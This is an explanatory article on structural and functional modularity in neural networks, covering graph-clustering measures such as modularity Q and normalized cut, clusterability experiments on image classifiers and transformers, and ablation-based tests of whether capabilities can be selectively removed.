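# Structural and functional modularity in neural networks

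## What is the difference between structural and functional modularity?

A system is modular when it divides into parts that work largely independently. An artificial neural network can be modular in two senses. It is structurally modular when its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, fall into separable blocks. It is functionally modular when its capabilities are separable, so that someone could change or remove one without affecting the others. The difference matters to anyone trying to remove an unwanted ability from a model by cutting out the part that seems to hold it.

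### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight of that connection, adds up the products together with one further number, the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer receives the raw data, the output layer gives the prediction, and the hidden layers lie in between. In a feedforward network, the simplest design, each layer's output is the next layer's input. A recurrent network also has connections that loop back, so earlier inputs affect how it processes the current one.

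Training starts from random parameters. A program runs examples through the network, measures the errors with a single number called the loss, and calculates how a small change to each parameter would raise or lower that number. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times. Because the loss measures only the answers, the basic procedure doesn't reward a network for keeping its arithmetic separate from its grammar. Any internal order is a by-product of the data, the architecture and the path that training happened to take.

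Most large language models are transformers, the standard architecture for them according to Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025). A transformer first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers called its embedding. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers that alternates between attention layers and feed-forward (MLP) layers. Each attention layer has many heads, which work in parallel to move information from one token's position to another's. The feed-forward layers then process each position separately. A last step turns the result into a prediction of the next token.

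*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. A layer near the bottom can therefore influence one near the top directly, as if a set of "virtual weights" ran between them. The boxes in a diagram of a transformer are separate in one sense, but they are all connected through this stream.

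To find out what a part of a network does, researchers ablate it. They switch off its neurons or parameters, usually by setting them to zero, and see what the network can no longer do. Neurologists similarly learn what parts of the brain do by studying injuries that have already happened.

### The two definitions

Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's parameters divide into blocks with strong connections inside and weak connections between them. A block is any set of parameters that the architecture or a clustering algorithm marks off, regardless of what the set does. Structural modularity depends only on the weights. The network can be treated as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as edge strengths, and scores such as modularity Q and the normalized cut measure how clustered the graph is. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial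 Neural Networks*, also define modularity by patterns of connection.

Functional modularity is the degree to which different capabilities depend on different parameters, so that one can be changed or removed without affecting the others. A capability here is something a network can do, measured by its performance on a stated set of tasks. Measuring functional modularity requires running the network, intervening on it and observing what changes, because inspecting the weights is not enough. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, call the central requirement separate modifiability, meaning that impairing one module should not affect how another works.

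Papers use the term "functional modularity" inconsistently. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) divide methods into structural ones, which look at weights, and functional ones, which look at activations, the values that neurons take as the network runs. They describe the relation between the two as unclear. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes the modularity score Q twice on a single network, once from the weights and once from the correlations between neurons' activity. Correlations are weaker evidence of function than the effects of interfering with the network, though. Béna and Goodman borrow a comparison from the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson, in which pictures of a car's speedometer show its speed but very little about what makes it move.

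### Four combinations

Since the definitions appeal to different facts, a network can have both properties, either one alone, or neither.

A toy network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs can be modular in both senses. Task A is to double the number at the first input and return the result at the first output. Task B is the same for the second input and second output. The network does one task at a time, with the other input set to zero, and only the current task's output counts. The first input connects only to the first hidden neuron, which connects only to the first output, and the second set is connected the same way. The network is structurally modular because no weights connect these two chains, and functionally modular because cutting one chain removes one task and leaves the other intact.

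If the same six neurons are rewired so that both inputs feed both hidden neurons and both hidden neurons feed both outputs, the network has eight connections. Each has a weight of 1, and the hidden neurons pass on their totals. A 3 at the first input puts a 3 in each hidden neuron and a 6 at the first output, so task A still works, and so does task B. Q never rises above zero, however the graph is divided into groups. But task A uses four of the weights and task B uses the other four, so deleting task A's weights leaves task B unchanged. The network has functional modularity without structural modularity, and both hidden neurons serve both tasks.

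Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks to read four numbers and produce two separate sums, a + b and c + d, each modulo 100. The hidden layers had no built-in division. The researchers then learned a mask that switched each weight on or off, to find which weights sufficed for the first sum. With only those weights, a recurrent network scored 100% on the first sum and 1%, which is chance, on the second. With those weights removed, it scored 2% on the first and 100% on the second. A feedforward network separated the sums less cleanly, scoring 20% and 94% after the removal. Csordás and colleagues studied weights because unrelated computations can share neurons that only pass signals along. They also suspect that the sums separated largely because each had its own inputs and outputs, so the result may depend more on that arrangement than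 on the arithmetic.

The opposite case is a network in neat blocks that all work on every task. Suppose a network looks at a handwritten digit and answers one of two questions, whether the digit is even and whether it is above four. One dense block recognises the digit, a second dense block turns the digit into an answer, and a thin bundle of connections runs between them. On paper the weights divide beautifully. But both questions need both blocks, and deleting either block ruins both answers. (If "recognising digits" had been on the list of capabilities, the first block would have looked more specialized. Any verdict on functional modularity depends on which capabilities one has listed.)

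Blocks arranged side by side can overlap in function just as thoroughly. Béna and Goodman gave each half of a recurrent network its own handwritten digit and set a task in which the halves needed to exchange only one bit, whether the other digit was odd or even. Each half could therefore have specialized in its own digit. The structural modularity measure Q cannot exceed 0.5 for two equal halves. Even when Q was above 0.4, meaning that fewer than about one in nine of the possible connections between the halves existed, the halves specialized only weakly. They specialized strongly only when almost none of those connections remained.

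The remaining case is a network with neither property. A densely connected network trained on the same two questions about digits would be an obvious candidate, since the weights that help to recognise the digit serve both questions. Showing that a real network belongs here is hard, because it may have a separation that nobody has looked for in the right way. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) re-examined a type of recurrent network that earlier work had judged to lack modular structure. The network had learned eleven small cognitive tasks, including responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. Saha and colleagues scored how selectively ablation could damage either of those two tasks while sparing the other. Ablating neurons scored 0.00, meaning no selectivity. When they instead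 searched for combinations of neurons, which are directions in the space of the network's activity, and ablated those, the score rose to 0.47.

That separation is partial, well below the 0.70 that the same method reached in a related network with a different activation function. It also makes deletion difficult, because each direction spans many neurons and there is no separate set of parameters to remove.

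Researchers have not settled which of the four cases describes large language models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared 46 tasks and found that the models use overlapping neurons for tasks that rely on the same brain network in people, and distinct neurons for tasks that rely on different brain networks.

### Simon's rooms and Fodor's faculties

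The structural idea owes much to Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) described nearly decomposable systems, whose subsystems interact weakly but not negligibly. His example is a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles in any one room will reach roughly the same temperature after a few hours, though the rooms may still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at almost one temperature. In a table of the rates of heat flow between every pair of cubicles, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, one per room, and the other entries are zero or small.

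Simon concluded that each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. The structure of his rooms therefore does determine their behaviour, and Simon and the economist Albert Ando had proved the same for the general case in a 1961 paper. The argument does not apply to trained networks, because a few connections can still be strong. A wall fixes the rate at which heat leaks through it, but training adjusts the connections between two blocks, and a single strong connection can carry the fact that the other block's answer depends on.

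The functional idea comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) set out to revive faculty psychology, the old view that the mind contains many fundamentally different kinds of mechanism. His modules are systems such as those for seeing faces or parsing sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine features he gave them. The most important is informational encapsulation, which means that a module can use only its inputs and its own store of information, not what the rest of the mind knows. This is why the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal.

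Two items in that account correspond to the two senses of modularity in neural networks. A system is dissociable if damage can disable it with little effect on others, as when a brain injury leaves a person unable to recognize faces but otherwise thinking normally. It is strongly localized if it occupies a limited stretch of circuitry that does nothing else. Fodor thought that perception and language were modular and that the central systems, which form beliefs and make plans, were not. Later writers, among them Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers, have argued that the central systems are modular too. General reasoning, which draws on everything at once, is the unsettled part of that dispute and also the hard part of dividing a language model into modules.

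### Why people want modules

Simon illustrated the benefits of modularity with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build watches of a thousand parts and are often interrupted by the telephone. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, so he loses only the one he is working on. If they are interrupted once every hundred parts, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

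Engineers hope for similar benefits from modular networks, which would be easier to interpret because one could study each part separately. They would also be easier to repair. Amer and Maul point out that errors are simpler to locate when each module has its own job, and that designers can add functions without disturbing the old ones. Csordás and colleagues stress reuse, since a network that applies one multiplier everywhere gets more training examples for it from the same data than a network that learns multiplication separately in each place. They add that if two functions use disjoint weights, training one cannot overwrite the other. Lange and colleagues caution that strict separation can be counterproductive because functions often need to share information. For example, knowing what an object is helps in finding where it is.

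The most ambitious of these hopes is selective removal, which means taking a dangerous ability out of a model and keeping the rest. Developers usually infer that the capability is gone because they deleted the block. That inference is sound for the two separate chains in the toy network, but it fails if a second block had learned the same task, and it can fail if part of what the task needs was never in the block. Answering a chemistry question takes knowledge of chemistry, but it also takes general abilities that many tasks use, such as parsing language, recalling common facts and reasoning step by step. Much of this may sit in shared parameters, such as the embeddings and attention layers, which the deletion leaves in place. A low score on a chemistry test after the deletion shows that the block was necessary for that performance, but the model may still hold most of what it would need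 to regain the ability.

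## How is structural modularity measured, and how clustered are trained networks?

Researchers measure structural modularity by dividing a network's weight graph into groups with little connection weight between them, then comparing the result with the result for random weights. They have done this thoroughly for small image classifiers but have only begun to do it for transformers.

### From weights to a graph

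Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat every neuron as a node in a graph, including the inputs and outputs. Edges connect neurons in adjacent layers, and each edge's strength is the absolute value of the weight between them, ignoring biases. The edges have no direction, although information in a feedforward network flows only one way. Amer and Maul note that most researchers accept this simplification because it keeps the problem tractable.

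A neuron's degree is the sum of its edges, and a group's volume is the sum of its neurons' degrees. An edge inside the group therefore counts twice in the volume, once for each end, while an edge that leaves the group counts once.

The earlier toy network of two chains has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. If each connection along a chain has weight 1.0 and each connection between the chains has weight 0.1, the graph has four strong edges and four weak ones, with a total weight of 4.4. Each chain has a volume of 4.4, and the edges between the chains have a combined weight of 0.4.

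### Modularity Q

The physicist Mark Newman developed the score Q with Michelle Girvan to find communities in networks of any kind. It is the share of connection weight that lies inside groups, minus the share one would expect if connections fell at random:

Q = Σ [ w(c)/m − (vol(c)/2m)² ]

The sum runs over the groups c, where w(c) is the weight inside a group, vol(c) is its volume and m is the total weight of all the edges. The squared term is the share of weight we would expect inside group c if we cut every edge in the middle and joined the loose ends at random. An end belongs to group c with probability vol(c)/2m, so both ends of an edge belong to it with that probability squared.

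In the example, each chain holds 2.0 of the 4.4 units of weight and half of the volume. Q is therefore 2 × (2.0/4.4 − 0.25), or 0.41, which is close to the maximum of 0.5 for two equal groups.

Q scores a single division of a network, and Lange and colleagues define the modularity of the whole network as the highest Q over all possible divisions. This definition also determines the number of groups, which is useful because, as Amer and Maul point out, nobody knows the number or size of the groups in a neural network beforehand.

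However, the random baseline in Q fits layered networks badly. It allows any neuron to connect to any other, but a feedforward network only connects neighbouring layers. For example, a network with four equal layers, where every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer with the same weight, is not modular in any ordinary sense. But if the first two layers form one group and the last two form another, two thirds of the weight lies inside the groups, compared with an expected half, so Q is 0.17. A positive Q is therefore not enough to show that a layered network has interesting structure.

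### Normalized cut and spectral clustering

Filan and colleagues used a different score. The simplest way to divide a graph is to find the cut that severs the least weight, but in practice this often separates a single node from everything else, as Gallier (2013) explains in *Notes on Elementary Spectral Graph Theory*. The computer scientists Jianbo Shi and Jitendra Malik, who wanted to divide photographs into regions, solved the problem by dividing the severed weight by the volume of each group. This is the normalized cut, or n-cut:

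n-cut = Σ cut(c)/vol(c)

Here cut(c) is the weight of the edges that leave group c. A single node now makes a poor group, because all of its edge weight leaves the group and its term in the sum is 1. In the example the n-cut is 0.4/4.4 + 0.4/4.4, or 0.18. Unlike with Q, lower values mean a more clusterable network.

Filan and colleagues also interpret the n-cut in terms of probability. If you pick one of the k groups at random, then pick one of the edge ends in that group with probability proportional to the edge's weight, the chance that the edge leaves the group is the n-cut divided by k. In the example, this chance is 0.09. This makes large values easier to interpret. If a network had 12 equal groups and spread its weight evenly among them, eleven twelfths of each group's weight would leave it and the n-cut would be 11.

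No known method finds the lowest n-cut quickly in a large graph (the problem is NP-hard), so researchers use an approximation, spectral clustering. Suppose each neuron i has a number xᵢ, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between neurons i and j. The sum of wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all edges is small when strongly connected neurons have similar numbers. Gallier shows that this sum divided by Σ dᵢxᵢ², where dᵢ is the degree of neuron i, equals the n-cut if the numbers take only two values, one per group, and their degree-weighted average is zero.

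Choosing the best two-valued numbers is the hard problem. If the numbers may take any value, the problem becomes easy, and the answer is an eigenvector of the matrix

L = D⁻¹(D − A)

where A is the table of edge strengths and D holds the degrees along its diagonal. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue gives every neuron the same number and is no help. In the example, the next one gives +1 to every neuron in one chain and −1 to every neuron in the other, and its eigenvalue is 0.18, the same as the n-cut.

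To divide a network into k groups, the algorithm takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which give each neuron k coordinates. It then uses k-means to group neurons whose coordinates are close together. The division is usually good but may not be the best one, so the reported n-cut can be higher than the true minimum.

### The same function with a different score

Suppose the hidden neurons in the example are ReLU neurons, which pass on positive totals unchanged and turn negative totals into zero. If we multiply the first hidden neuron's incoming weights by 10, along with its bias if it has one, its output becomes ten times as large. If we then multiply its outgoing weights by 0.1, the network's outputs receive the same values as before for every input.

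The graph does change, though, because the strong edge into that neuron now has a weight of 10 and the weak one a weight of 1. The weight between the chains rises from 0.4 to 1.21, and the volumes of the chains become 21.41 and 5.21. The n-cut of the same division rises from 0.18 to 0.29, and Q falls from 0.41 to 0.22. The two chains no longer give the lowest n-cut, since moving the first output into the other chain lowers it to 0.28. With a factor of 1,000 instead of 10, the n-cut of the two chains rises to just above 1 and Q falls to zero.

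N-cut and Q therefore depend on the particular weights, not just the function they compute, so two networks that behave identically can have very different scores. The scores can still be useful, because ordinary training is unlikely to rescale a single neuron a thousandfold, as in the example, and networks trained by the same recipe should have roughly comparable scales. The problem becomes serious when someone trains a network to get a good score. Filan and colleagues did this and noted that training could lower the n-cut by rescaling neurons without making the network any more modular "in any real sense". They therefore reset each hidden neuron's incoming weights to a fixed overall size after every training step.

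### Clusterability in image classifiers

Others had grouped neurons into modules before, but Filan and colleagues were the first to check systematically whether trained networks are more clustered than random ones. Their main networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain feedforward networks, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, trained on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They then pruned the networks, gradually deleting weights during further training until 90% were gone. They included pruning because pressure to keep connections few may be one cause of modularity in living things.

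They measured absolute and relative clusterability. Absolute clusterability is the n-cut itself, with the graph divided into k = 12 groups. Relative clusterability compares the n-cut with those of 50 copies of the network in which they had randomly shuffled the weights within each layer. Each copy has the same weights as the original, including the zeros, but in random places. If the trained network scores lower than every copy, its clustering must come from the arrangement of the weights. This comparison is needed because any unevenness in the weights makes a graph easier to divide, even when the unevenness is random.

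Filan and colleagues trained five networks in each condition, some with techniques used to prevent overfitting. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. L1 regularization penalizes the absolute values of the weights, and L2 regularization penalizes their squares. The table gives the average results.

| Network and training | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Runs that beat all 50 copies |
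|---|---|---|---|
| MLP on MNIST, not pruned | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP on MNIST, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP on MNIST, pruned, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP on MNIST, pruned, L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| MLP on MNIST, pruned, L2 | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Small convolutional network on MNIST, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
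| VGG on CIFAR-10, pruned, dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Randomly initialized MLPs had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, so training made these networks more clusterable, and pruning made them more so. Most of the effect of pruning comes from sparsity alone, since the n-cuts of the shuffled copies fall by almost as much as those of the trained networks. Dropout widened the gap between the trained networks and their shuffled copies. This is surprising because dropout might be expected to make each neuron rely on many inputs, as an earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), remarks.

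These effects are consistent but small. Dividing by 12 gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leaves the group, which is about 86% before training, 84% after ordinary training, and 70% for the pruned networks with dropout. Even in those pruned networks, far more weight runs between groups than within them. The 2020 version, which used four groups, described its networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

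Pruned networks trained with L1 regularization were hardly more clusterable than untrained ones, while their shuffled copies had extremely low n-cuts. A plausible explanation is that L1 leaves a few large weights among many tiny ones. In the trained network, the large weights would be linked to one another. Shuffling would scatter them, so that they connect small, isolated sets of neurons that are easy to separate from the rest. L2 regularization sometimes produced an n-cut near zero because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained those networks until the score rose, reasoning that it didn't reflect the structure of most of the network. This is defensible, but the L2 averages therefore leave out some runs.

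### Where the clustering comes from

Clustering seems to depend on a network learning something, even if only arbitrary labels, rather than on the training procedure alone. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 images of pure noise with random labels, which the networks could not learn. Before pruning, the n-cuts stayed where they were at initialization, and after pruning they matched those of the shuffled copies (9.34 against 9.33). Training for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) made no difference. When they cut the set to 3,000 images and trained without dropout, the networks memorized every label, and all ten were more clusterable than all of their shuffled copies (n-cuts of 8.75 against 9.15).

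They also tested whether the clustering comes entirely from which connections survive pruning. They shuffled only the surviving weights, which leaves the wiring unchanged. These copies were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones, so the pattern of pruned connections contributed to the clustering. The trained networks were more clusterable still, so the sizes of the remaining weights mattered too.

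Their favoured hypothesis was that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things independently. The "halves" datasets put two squeezed images side by side. In the "same" version, both images show the same class, and the network must identify it. In the "different" version, the classes are unrelated and the network must output their sum modulo 10, so it would help to process each half separately and combine the results at the end. The pruned MNIST networks fit the hypothesis well. Their n-cut was 0.72 below that of the shuffled copies for different halves and only 0.11 below for matching halves. With Fashion-MNIST, the gap was 0.41 for different halves and 0.35 for matching halves, and in absolute terms the networks trained on different halves were slightly less clusterable than those trained on matching halves.

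Another experiment found evidence against a related idea, that separate regions of a network handle separate kinds of input. Filan and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of MNIST digits and pictures of vertical lines, which the networks had to count. If a region had formed for each kind of picture, these networks should have had a lower n-cut than networks trained on either dataset alone. Their n-cut was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. Filan and colleagues add that it is hard to generalize from this result because the line dataset is artificial.

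The number of groups also matters. Results for 4, 7 and 10 groups agreed with those for 12, but with two groups no network was significantly more clusterable than its copies. The researchers conjecture that the results hold for any number of groups that is not too small. The layered-network problem from the discussion of Q probably explains the two-group result. If a tenth of the weights in each layer survived and all were of similar size, cutting the MLP between its first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of about 0.34, close to the 0.31 to 0.33 that the trained networks scored. Shuffling weights within layers doesn't change the n-cut of a split between layers, so the copies do equally well.

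### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, gave mixed results. Here each node is a channel (the output of one set of filters), and the strength of an edge is the sum of the absolute weights in the filter that connects two channels. In a small network with three convolutional layers, pruning didn't make the network more clusterable than its shuffled copies. Without pruning, networks trained on MNIST with L2 regularization had a much lower n-cut than their shuffled copies (8.05 against 10.25), but after pruning they were less clusterable than their copies.

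VGG, a deeper network, also usually failed the test when Filan and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It passed when they combined dropout with pruning, which is not standard practice.

They then examined six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and compared each with 100 shuffled copies. All six were more clusterable than at least 99 of their copies, but the margins differ greatly. VGG-16 had an n-cut of 7.80, against an average of 8.21 for its copies. ResNet-50 had a far lower n-cut, 4.13, but its copies averaged 4.19. Nearly all of ResNet-50's absolute clusterability therefore comes from its architecture and its mix of large and small weights, and the arrangement of weights learned in training adds about 1%. The result is still statistically significant because the copies' scores hardly vary.

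*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) examined whether the groups that spectral clustering finds perform different functions. Filan and colleagues had looked only at the weights of image classifiers.

### Why transformers are harder

In a plain feedforward network, each weight joins one neuron to another, so the graph is easy to draw. In a transformer, no weight joins neurons in adjacent layers, because the layers are connected only through the residual stream. In OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 small, this stream holds 768 numbers for each token.

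We could treat those 768 numbers as nodes, but then every component in every layer would connect to the same nodes. The choice of nodes would also be fairly arbitrary, which is a worse form of the rescaling problem. If we ignore the normalization steps between layers, we can rotate the coordinates of the whole stream and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to get a model that computes the same function with entirely different weights.

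The alternative is to draw an edge directly from each component that writes to the residual stream to each later component that reads from it. This produces about 630 million edges for GPT-2 small. Because an attention head is a set of matrices, a connection between two heads must also be reduced to a single number. Each head reads the stream in three ways, through queries and keys that determine which tokens it attends to and values that determine what it copies from them. How much information moves from one token to another depends on the text, so it can't be read from the weights alone.

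To get around the difficulty, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, adapted Filan and colleagues' method to a single weight matrix at a time. They divided the neurons on each side of a matrix into clusters and measured the fraction of the squared weight that stayed inside a cluster. With two clusters, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.6, where a random network would score 0.5. They report similar results for Pythia-70m, a very small language model, and call the clusters "highly enmeshed". But a cluster in one matrix need not line up with a cluster in the next, so this method can't detect a block that runs through several layers.

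Another way to measure modularity is to use activity instead of weights. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) correlates the 4,096 units of a model's residual stream over 1,000 samples and links each unit to the 20 others it correlates with most strongly. It finds between 6 and 87 communities per layer. These communities depend on which texts the researchers chose, so they are not evidence of structural modularity as defined here.

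### Wiring diagrams from weights

Two projects from 2026 build graphs of transformers from the weights. Both start from the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021 to test whether one attention head reads what an earlier head has written. If W is the matrix with which the earlier head writes and R is the matrix with which the later head reads, the score is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

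where ‖·‖ is the overall size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. C is zero when the later head is blind to everything the earlier head writes.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that C gives most weight to the few directions where the matrices are strongest, and that rewriting the weights in a simpler form before the analysis changes it substantially. Each head in GPT-2 small reads from and writes to 64-dimensional subspaces of the residual stream. Their alternative score ignores magnitudes and measures how much two of these subspaces overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 64 for identical subspaces.

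The two scores rank head pairs similarly overall, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either score, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Selecting on high scores lowers a correlation by itself, which explains some of the drop. The disagreement is still a problem for finding modules, because a wiring diagram consists of these strongest pairs.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) keeps the magnitudes, reasoning that a direction matters more if the writer transmits strongly along it and the reader amplifies it. Wang extends C to neurons and embeddings and applies it to every pair of components in seven models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. Because the formula divides by the size of both matrices, scaling a neuron's weights up on one side and down on the other leaves C unchanged, which avoids the rescaling problem in the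 six-neuron example.

As with image classifiers, training creates structure that is absent at the start. In an untrained model, only 2–3% of head pairs score more than two standard deviations from what randomly oriented matrices would give, compared with 70–89% in the trained models. Many of these pairs score below chance, which means that the two heads use directions that overlap less than random ones would. Snapshots of the Pythia models taken throughout training show that strong couplings appear within the first thousand steps and below-chance scores develop later.

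To get a usable graph of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, Wang kept only the pairs of heads that stood out from other pairs the same number of layers apart. That left 1,051 of 28,512 possible edges. A standard community-finding algorithm then divided the graph into five groups, and the division was stable over ten runs with different random starts. Each group spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers, as one would expect if components communicate over a shared stream. One group of 30 heads contains all five of the model's induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Switching off this group nearly eliminates that kind of copying.

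The five groups are not directly comparable with Filan and colleagues' clusters. They contain only attention heads, and dropping more than 96% of the possible edges probably makes the divisions look cleaner than they would in the full graph. Most pairs of neurons are aligned only at chance level, although GPT-2 small has 140,927 pairs whose directions align with a cosine of at least 0.2, where chance predicts 14. Wang also cautions that the map shows which channels the weights make possible, and that a strongly coupled pair may exchange little on any particular text.

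## How can one tell whether a network has functional modules?

Researchers look for functional modules by ablating parts of a network, by training masks that pick out the weights a task uses, or by grouping neurons that behave alike. These tests measure different properties, so a part of the network can qualify as a module by one test but not by another.

### Necessary, sufficient and exclusive

A block is necessary for a task if removing it worsens performance on the task. It is sufficient if it can perform the task with everything else switched off. It is exclusive to the task if removing it worsens performance on that task only.

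Suppose a network has learned to add in two separate chains of neurons, each of which is sufficient to give the right answer. Neither chain is necessary, so an experimenter who deletes one will see no loss in performance and might wrongly conclude that it had nothing to do with addition. By contrast, a language model's embeddings are necessary for every task, so they aren't exclusive to any, and they can't perform a task alone.

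Removing a block of a network deletes a dangerous ability without harming others only if the block is necessary for that ability and is used for nothing else. Showing that the block is sufficient for the ability establishes neither, because there may be a second copy elsewhere and the block may also support other abilities. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* describes an ideal modular network in which the overall task needs every sub-task, only one group of neurons performs each sub-task, and each group performs only one sub-task. Requiring a single group per sub-task rules out a second copy.

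### Why activity does not show need

The easiest way to look for a chemistry module is to give a network chemistry questions and note which neurons respond most strongly. Researchers have examined this kind of reasoning most thoroughly in image classifiers. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) scores how selectively a neuron responds to one class of image, such as cats:

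selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activity for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all the other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for every other class scores 0.8, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

A neuron's strong response to cats doesn't show that the network relies on it to recognise cats. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports little relationship between a neuron's selectivity and the accuracy lost when it is removed, and removing most single neurons hardly affected accuracy. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) found that deleting a selective neuron slightly improved performance, while deleting non-selective ones significantly reduced it. The selective neurons were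 still useful, since the networks did best when they had both kinds.

Overall accuracy hides some of the damage from removing a neuron. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that selectivity predicts a neuron's importance for specific classes reasonably well, even though it predicts overall accuracy poorly. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) explains that a network that loses a selective neuron may get worse at some classes and better at others, which leaves its overall accuracy unchanged. The class that gets worse is not always the one the neuron responded to. How well selectivity predicts importance for specific classes is debatable, since its correlation with the largest loss in any one class had a magnitude of only about 0.22. Some highly selective neurons were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

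Redundancy may account for some of the conflict. Experiments that removed neurons cumulatively instead of one at a time suggested that selectivity does help, as one would expect if several neurons carry the same information and the others can compensate when one is removed. The stage of training also matters. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that ablating selective neurons did more harm in the early epochs than later on.

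A neuron can respond to a topic without being necessary for the network's performance on that topic, because later layers ignore its output or other neurons supply the same information. Conversely, a neuron that responds equally to every topic may be necessary for all of them, and a search for "chemistry neurons" would miss it.

### Grouping neurons by what drives them or by what they affect

Lange and colleagues tested whether these two ways of thinking about a neuron's function lead to the same modules. They trained over 300 feedforward networks on handwritten digits and scored how similar each pair of neurons in a layer was, using different definitions of similarity. For each definition, they divided the layer into the groups that gave the highest Q.

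Two of their measures compare what drives the neurons, which they call upstream similarity. One counts neurons as similar if their activity rises and falls together across images, and the other if the same small changes to the pixels affect both. Two downstream measures compare what the neurons affect. One counts neurons as similar if small changes in their activity would push the network's outputs in the same direction, and the other if the effect of one neuron on the loss depends on the activity of the other. Computing each measure with and without normalization gave eight in total.

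The upstream measures agreed with one another about which neurons belonged together, and so did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Lange and colleagues had expected all eight measures to broadly agree. The disagreement between the families persisted in wider and deeper networks. Training made the two families agree slightly more, and Lange and colleagues think that larger models and more structured tasks might bring them closer together.

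The downstream measures are the relevant ones for functional modularity as defined here, because it concerns what would change if part of the network were different. They are still only a substitute for ablation, because they predict the effect of a tiny change to a neuron, and switching it off completely is a large change.

Dropout raised Q more than the other training techniques Lange and colleagues tried, especially on the upstream measures, though they had expected it to lower Q. They think dropout makes neurons into near-copies of one another, so that if one drops out another can stand in. They suggest that this may also be why dropout made the weight graphs of image classifiers more clusterable in Filan and colleagues' experiments. If so, some of the clustering that looks like specialization is duplication, which makes a block harder to remove. Lange and colleagues call Q "only a quantitative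 proxy" for modular design, and doubt whether recognising digits has a meaningful modular solution.

### Ablation and the damage matrix

Ablation directly tests whether a capability needs particular neurons. To compare several capabilities, researchers choose the neurons most closely tied to each one, ablate each set in turn, and measure the damage to every capability. The results form a damage matrix, with a row for each set of ablated neurons and a column for each capability. Researchers have also computed damage matrices for large language models.

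Suppose a model scores 90% on chemistry questions and 90% on history questions. Ablating the 500 neurons most tied to chemistry lowers its chemistry score by 40 points and its history score by 6. Ablating the 500 most tied to history lowers its chemistry score by 5 points and its history score by 35. Each ablation mainly harms performance on the subject its neurons are tied to, which is what two functional modules would produce.

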